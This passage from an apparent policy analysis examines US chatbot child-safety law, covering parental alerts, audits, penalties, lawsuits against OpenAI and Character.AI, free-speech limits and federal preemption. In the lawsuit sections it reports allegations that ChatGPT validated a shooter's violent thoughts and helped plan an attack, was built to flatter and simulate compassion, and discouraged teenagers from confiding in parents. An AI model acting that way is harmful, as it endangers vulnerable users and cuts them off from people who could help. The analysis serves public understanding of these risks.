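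The rates are invented, and the calculation treats all 1,000 teenagers alike. If those in the greatest danger are the quickest to go silent, the case for alerts is weaker. A company could make a first estimate of *s* by comparing how often teenagers mention self-harm before and after they link an account. Families often link accounts because they are already worried, so the company would have to adjust for that.

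Alerting a parent can put some children in danger. A girl who wants to die because her stepfather abuses her could face retaliation if he receives the message. The exception in SB 1119 covers her only if the operator recognizes the abuse. She may have mentioned it weeks earlier in another conversation, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged messages would miss it. The law allows operators to remember information needed for a child's safety, so they could keep a note that a parent may be dangerous. That note would be sensitive, but it would be one of the more useful things to keep.

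A young person's sexuality or gender identity raises a similar problem, even in homes without violence. Suppose a boy is in despair because his classmates have found out that he is gay, and his parents don't know he is. An alert that quotes his messages would reveal it to them. A better alert would leave out his reasons and tell his parents only that he may be in danger and how to talk to him about suicide.

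Even a carefully worded alert may not be enough to protect the child. The operator must preserve the relevant conversations after sending it, and SB 1119 does not stop parents from requesting their child's personal information where California's privacy law allows it. Alarmed parents are likely to ask for everything. Legislators could protect children better by specifying what an alert should contain and when an operator may withhold a transcript.

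These objections are strongest against the August draft, which would have alerted parents to almost any conversation about suicide. They are much weaker when a child is likely to die that night and telling a parent might prevent it. The final law sets a sensible threshold for alerts but lets operators avoid sending them. A stricter rule could keep the threshold and the exception for dangerous homes, but require operators to alert any linked parent who is safe to tell.

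### What alerts require companies to know

To alert a parent, an operator must know that the user is a child and who the parent is. The Pennsylvania House was divided over collecting such information in September 2026. It voted 133 to 70 to pass a bill requiring safety protocols and disclosures, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). All 103 Democrats voted for the bill, as did 30 Republicans.

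Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the committee that handled the bill, called it an important start but wanted the details fixed before it became law. He objected that it would make companies "collect more information on everyone", including children. A company would then have a record that a user was a child. His objection was about ages and data, but it applies more strongly to alerts, which also require a record of the family relationship and the child's apparent state of mind.

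Alerts can work with little new data. The company already has the conversation, and a linked account needs only a way to reach the parent, such as an email address. Families can decline the link. The most sensitive new information is the judgment that a particular child was at risk, and the company needs a firm rule on how long to keep it when the alert turns out to be wrong.

### Trusted contacts for adults

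Adults generally have a right to keep their parents out of their affairs, so companies need an adult user's permission to alert someone. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact in advance and alerts that person only after human review.

Getting the user's consent in advance resolves most of the objections to alerts. The user decides who is safe to tell, and can choose a sister rather than a husband, for example. Advance consent also suits people whose suicidal thoughts come and go, because they can agree to alerts while they feel well and have them in place when the thoughts return.

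The people who most need a trusted contact may not name one. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT and hid her suicidal thoughts from the people around her, might well have left the setting blank. Others have nobody to name. A contact may also be asleep or abroad when the alert arrives, so the chatbot still has to offer a crisis line.

Teenagers could benefit from the same choice. SB 1119 defines "parent" as a parent or legal guardian, so an operator can't meet its notice duty by telling an aunt or an older brother. An operator could still voluntarily offer such a contact as a second option for children who fear what would happen at home. It would need to require that the contact be an adult, because a child might name a friend of the same age.

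### When a company calls the police

SB 1119 doesn't require operators to contact the police or an ambulance. The attorneys general's December 2025 letter asked companies only to publish a policy on reporting to the police. China's draft rules called for contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

The best-known case of a company not calling the police concerns violence against other people. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then died by suicide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert Canadian police. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent thoughts and helped her plan the attack. Banning a user ends the company's connection to them but does little to reduce the danger, and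 after the shooting OpenAI found that she had opened another account.

The case creates pressure to report more, but reporting suicide risk is different because a suicidal person can often be persuaded to accept help, while someone threatening a school can't be asked to consent to a report. Police at the door may frighten a person who has committed no crime, and neighbors may see them. When few users are at risk, most alerts can be false, so a company that called the police at the same threshold it uses to show a banner could send officers mostly to people who didn't need them.

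A company also may not know where to send help. It might have only an email address and a rough location, which isn't enough to find someone in an apartment building. Connecting the user to a crisis line is often the better first step, because a counselor can ask them where they are, who is with them and whether they will accept help.

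## Enforcement: audits, lawsuits and federal limits

Most of the duties in the new chatbot laws concern private conversations, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company complies. California relies on companies to test their own products and on auditors to check what they did, and it lets prosecutors and some families sue. Families and state governments have also sued under much older laws. Congress and the White House have been negotiating over whether to override the states' AI rules.

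### What companies must test and report

From July 2027, SB 1119 requires risk assessments that describe the operator's testing methods and summarize its results for each covered harm, according to GovBuddy's copy of the law as enacted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests, which is sensible because companies can train a model to do well on a public benchmark. Operators must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find. But the law sets no passing score, so an operator with a well-documented assessment could still release a chatbot that failed a quarter of SAFE-Teen's criteria.

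The law also gives operators a reason not to look closely for risks to children. A large operator needs a new audit before releasing an update if an assessment shows that the update increases those risks, but can wait for its next scheduled audit if the assessment shows no increase.

Teachers and therapists may notice a dangerous pattern before a company does. Operators must give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the state attorney general must set up a consumer complaint system by January 2028. The June draft would also have let people read the reports that others had sent to a company. The final law omits this, so a parent who reports a frightening exchange can't find out whether 50 others have reported the same thing.

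SB 243's yearly reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention also begin in July 2027, and the office will publish the data. The California Legislature's text limits the reports to the number of crisis referrals and the operator's protocols, so they won't show how many people received a referral or how many were minors. An operator that showed one person a crisis number 100 times would report the same total as one that referred 100 people once each. Legislators could fix this by also asking for the number of users referred and the total number of users, neither of which would identify anyone.

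### What an auditor could check

Large operators that admit children must have an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Until 2032, the law exempts operators whose revenue was under $500 million in the previous year. This will probably exempt most companion apps, although Liao and colleagues found that the companion apps they tested handled suicidal users worse than most assistants did.

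An auditor with enough access could answer many of the questions that outside researchers can't. For example, an auditor could:

- take accounts whose owners' ages are known and count how many minors the operator treats as adults
- run conversations labeled by clinicians through the operator's classifier and measure how many people at risk it misses
- review a sample of imminent threats and find out how quickly the operator alerted a parent or offered a crisis line
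- open child accounts and check that the time limits work and the helpline numbers are current

SB 1119 doesn't require any of these checks. The auditor must report whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and must describe the operator's own tests of its safeguards. The law guarantees access to necessary documentation but doesn't mention chat logs or classifiers. An audit could therefore consist mostly of reading the company's files, and KORA's tests suggest that this would make a product look safer than it is.

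Industry groups doubt that audits are worthwhile. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that there were too few AI auditors and that audits could expose sensitive business information. TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than strong internal testing does. The final law addresses the confidentiality concern by letting operators restrict auditors' notes and require auditors to work on the operators' premises. It also gives auditors more than two years to prepare.

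A separate law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Lawmakers wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section and made the choice between them depend on AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9, so the shorter version should apply. It omits the longer version's ban on paying auditors according to their findings, presumably because lawmakers expected the registry's standards to cover such conflicts of interest.

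### Penalties and the narrowed right to sue

Public prosecutors in California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left the default time limits off for 200,000 children could owe up to $1 billion, while one that negligently failed to refer a single suicidal child to a crisis line could owe at most $5,000. When one child is seriously injured, a lawsuit by the family is the larger threat to the operator.

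Lawmakers weakened that threat during the summer. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that amendments on the Friday before the final vote narrowed when families could sue, but it does not list the amendments. The table compares the June 25 draft with the law as passed.

| | June 25 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly, under rules written by the attorney general | Every two years, with smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
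| Who gets the audit report | The attorney general, who could share it with prosecutors and researchers | The attorney general gets a summary, and the full report only for cause; the public gets a shorter summary |
| What families can sue over | Any violation that causes actual harm | Harm from violations of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful outputs |
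| Minimum harm | None beyond actual harm | More than $1,000 if financial; serious distress if emotional |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Not listed |

Some of this narrowing is reasonable. Business groups had complained that public prosecutors could seek punitive damages for each reminder an operator failed to display, without showing that anyone was hurt. The final law no longer lists punitive damages, though prosecutors can still seek civil penalties without proving harm. The minimum levels of harm apply only to families' suits, and they should not prevent a suit by the family of a child who died.

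Families can't sue under SB 1119 over faulty age checks, missing risk assessments or misuse of a child's data. They can enforce the duty to notify parents of an imminent threat, but not the duty to tell a parent that a child has already seriously self-harmed, which is in another part of the law. Senator Padilla's office is therefore only partly right to include parental notice among the rules that families can enforce.

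SB 1119 leaves other legal claims intact, so a family can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. SB 243's right to sue also remains. It provides at least $1,000 per violation and covers operators that engage with users without a proper crisis protocol. TechNet objected that one conversation could lead to three overlapping cases, two of them private. That objection is fair, but a grieving family may be glad not to depend on a single list of violations.

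### Families against the companies

Most of the families' cases rest on long-established injury law. A family can argue product liability, meaning that a product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, or negligence, meaning that the company was careless. Either way, the family must prove that the company's failure helped cause the injury. That is difficult after a suicide, because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not legally responsible.

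*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, led to the most important ruling so far. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its weak age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the characters expressed.

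No other court has to follow this ruling, and Conway decided only that the case could continue. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review her reasoning or a jury could decide what caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine's parents make similar claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco Superior Court. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn of its dangers and was negligent. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says he broke its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. The permission argument seems weak, because OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents.

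Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The company's liability was still unresolved in November, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, which describes families learning in a San Francisco courtroom whether the law can hold it responsible.

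In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing about the plan and was not obliged to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that defense, companies that scan conversations closely will find it harder to use than competitors that don't, which could discourage close scanning. Laws that require companies to detect suicide risk reduce the advantage of scanning less.

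Another possible defense for technology companies is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because a chatbot writes its own replies. A company that calls those replies its own speech may strengthen its First Amendment defense, but it weakens any Section 230 claim that the words came from someone else.

### State attorneys general and the FTC

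A state suing under its consumer protection law generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death. It can win by showing that the company misled the public, for instance by calling a product safe despite knowing of serious risks.

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first state case against a chatbot company. Lawyers at O'Melveny describe the case in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state alleges that Character.AI presented its service as safe for minors even though its age checks and filters were easy to get around. It also alleges that one minor mentioned an intention to die by suicide more than 50 times, and that the company neither notified her parents nor connected her with help. Kentucky wants an injunction, penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations. Character.AI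 could raise the free-speech defense it used against Garcia, but the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over alleged safety risks in ChatGPT. Its attorney general had opened an investigation in April into whether the chatbot helped the suspect in the Florida State shooting. Eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

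The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say the company misled consumers about the dangers. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing what they tell it with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI, which have little to do with consumer deception and may be harder to get from a judge.

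OpenAI answers that no system is perfect, that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It has also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The states can use that admission to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, while the company can argue that it told the public.

Attorneys general from both parties are suing OpenAI, but seven of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 over social media. Nearly three years after that suit, in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. Levy notes that those protections did not bind Meta's competitors.

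The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots, limit children's use and make money from engagement. The commission used a power meant for studying an industry, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The commission can publish what it learns or use it to open investigations. The inquiry could be valuable even without a lawsuit, because parents and researchers can't force the companies to answer these questions.

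### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech. If it does not protect a chatbot's replies, a state can regulate them much as it regulates car brakes. If it does protect them, a rule aimed at what a chatbot may express will usually have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and that there is no less restrictive way to achieve it.

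Assembly staff argue that a state can stop an AI system that operates on its own. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that a toaster has no free-speech rights. They also rely on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The majority indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms when they use algorithms to carry out their editorial choices. Barrett suggested that this protection might weaken if an AI system made the choices itself. A language model seems to fit her description, since its developers don't write or approve each reply.

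But the case for protecting AI speech can rest on people's rights, even if chatbots have none. Sunstein himself warns that restricting AI speech can violate the rights of human beings. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, few judges would uphold the ban merely because software wrote the criticism, since people have a right to read it. The staff analysis also quotes Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who observe that AI programs have no self to express. But their article concludes that AI output should generally have First Amendment protection, mostly because of users' rights.

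Courts may therefore protect most chatbot output while still allowing some rules for children. As of July 2026, judges were only beginning to consider the question. The table gives a rough estimate of how vulnerable the main rules are to legal challenge, based on cases about other media and human speakers.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that the chatbot is AI | The Supreme Court let states require factual statements in advertising (1985) | Low |
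| Limits on memory, notifications and time | A federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand while a challenge continued (2025) | Moderate |
| Risk assessments | The same court blocked a California rule that made companies assess whether children might see harmful material (2024) | Moderate |
| Age checks | The Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic websites (2025) | Moderate to high for general-purpose assistants |
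| Bans on flattery, opinions or romance | The Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors (2011) | High for the broadest bans |

California's approach to age is easier to defend when the chatbot only has to accept a signal from a phone. Browser users may face stricter checks. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect those checks to follow regulations that the state attorney general proposed in May under a separate social media law. The proposed rules would accept face scans, government ID and cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. An adult who wants to ask a lawful question anonymously would have a stronger objection to a face scan than to an age signal from a phone.

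Bans on encouraging suicide are probably less vulnerable to legal challenge than they look, but a court could still strike them down. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. That case involved a man who had written to adults. States have more room to protect children, and a rule for one product leaves people free to discuss suicide elsewhere. A legislature worried about a challenge could put practical assistance and encouragement in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

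New York's rules against flattery and personal opinions are more vulnerable. They cover much harmless speech, and a judge could find them too vague for a company to know what it must avoid. California's ban on "excessive" praise covers less and requires only reasonable measures, but the American Innovators Network made much the same complaint about the June draft's wording on sycophancy. SB 1119 allows a court to remove an invalid provision and leave the rest in force.

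### The fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, or set a national rule and forbid states to go further. A president can't override a valid state law by executive order alone.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told White House advisers to recommend a federal law to preempt them. The order exempts child safety laws from that recommendation, but critics correctly point out that the exemption doesn't mention the task force. The Justice Department would still need a legal argument against a particular law, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute. Suing to block a child safety law would also be hard to explain to voters.

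The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 recommended age assurance and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but warned against open-ended liability. It would have let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children. This could be narrower than the December exemption, because a court might decide that laws applying only to AI, such as SB 1119 and New York's law on unsafe features, are not generally applicable. A case like Kentucky's would probably survive, because a consumer protection law applies to every business.

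In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If an override like this covered chatbot laws and began in early 2027, it would suspend SB 1119's main duties before they took effect. Many state officials oppose any such pause, including 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress against one in November 2025.

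A few days later, the White House offered to accept the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorized digital replicas of people if Congress would block state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free-speech groups objected. The Kids Online Safety Act is the Senate bill built around a duty of care, which the House left out of the package it passed on June 29.

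The duty of care matters more if Congress also blocks state law. A company can follow every rule on a list and still ignore a danger the list omits. A duty of care would make it responsible for dangers it should have foreseen. Opponents worry that companies would remove lawful material to avoid lawsuits over such a broad standard. But if states could no longer fill the gaps, a federal law without the duty would cover only the dangers Congress had anticipated.

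In September, Senate negotiators proposed a broader deal that would place a duty of care on AI companies generally, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

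By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals and the state chatbot laws remained in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the White House will need their votes for any preemption law. They are likely to ask for a stronger duty of care or a right to sue in return, and the president could veto a bill that preempted too little state law.
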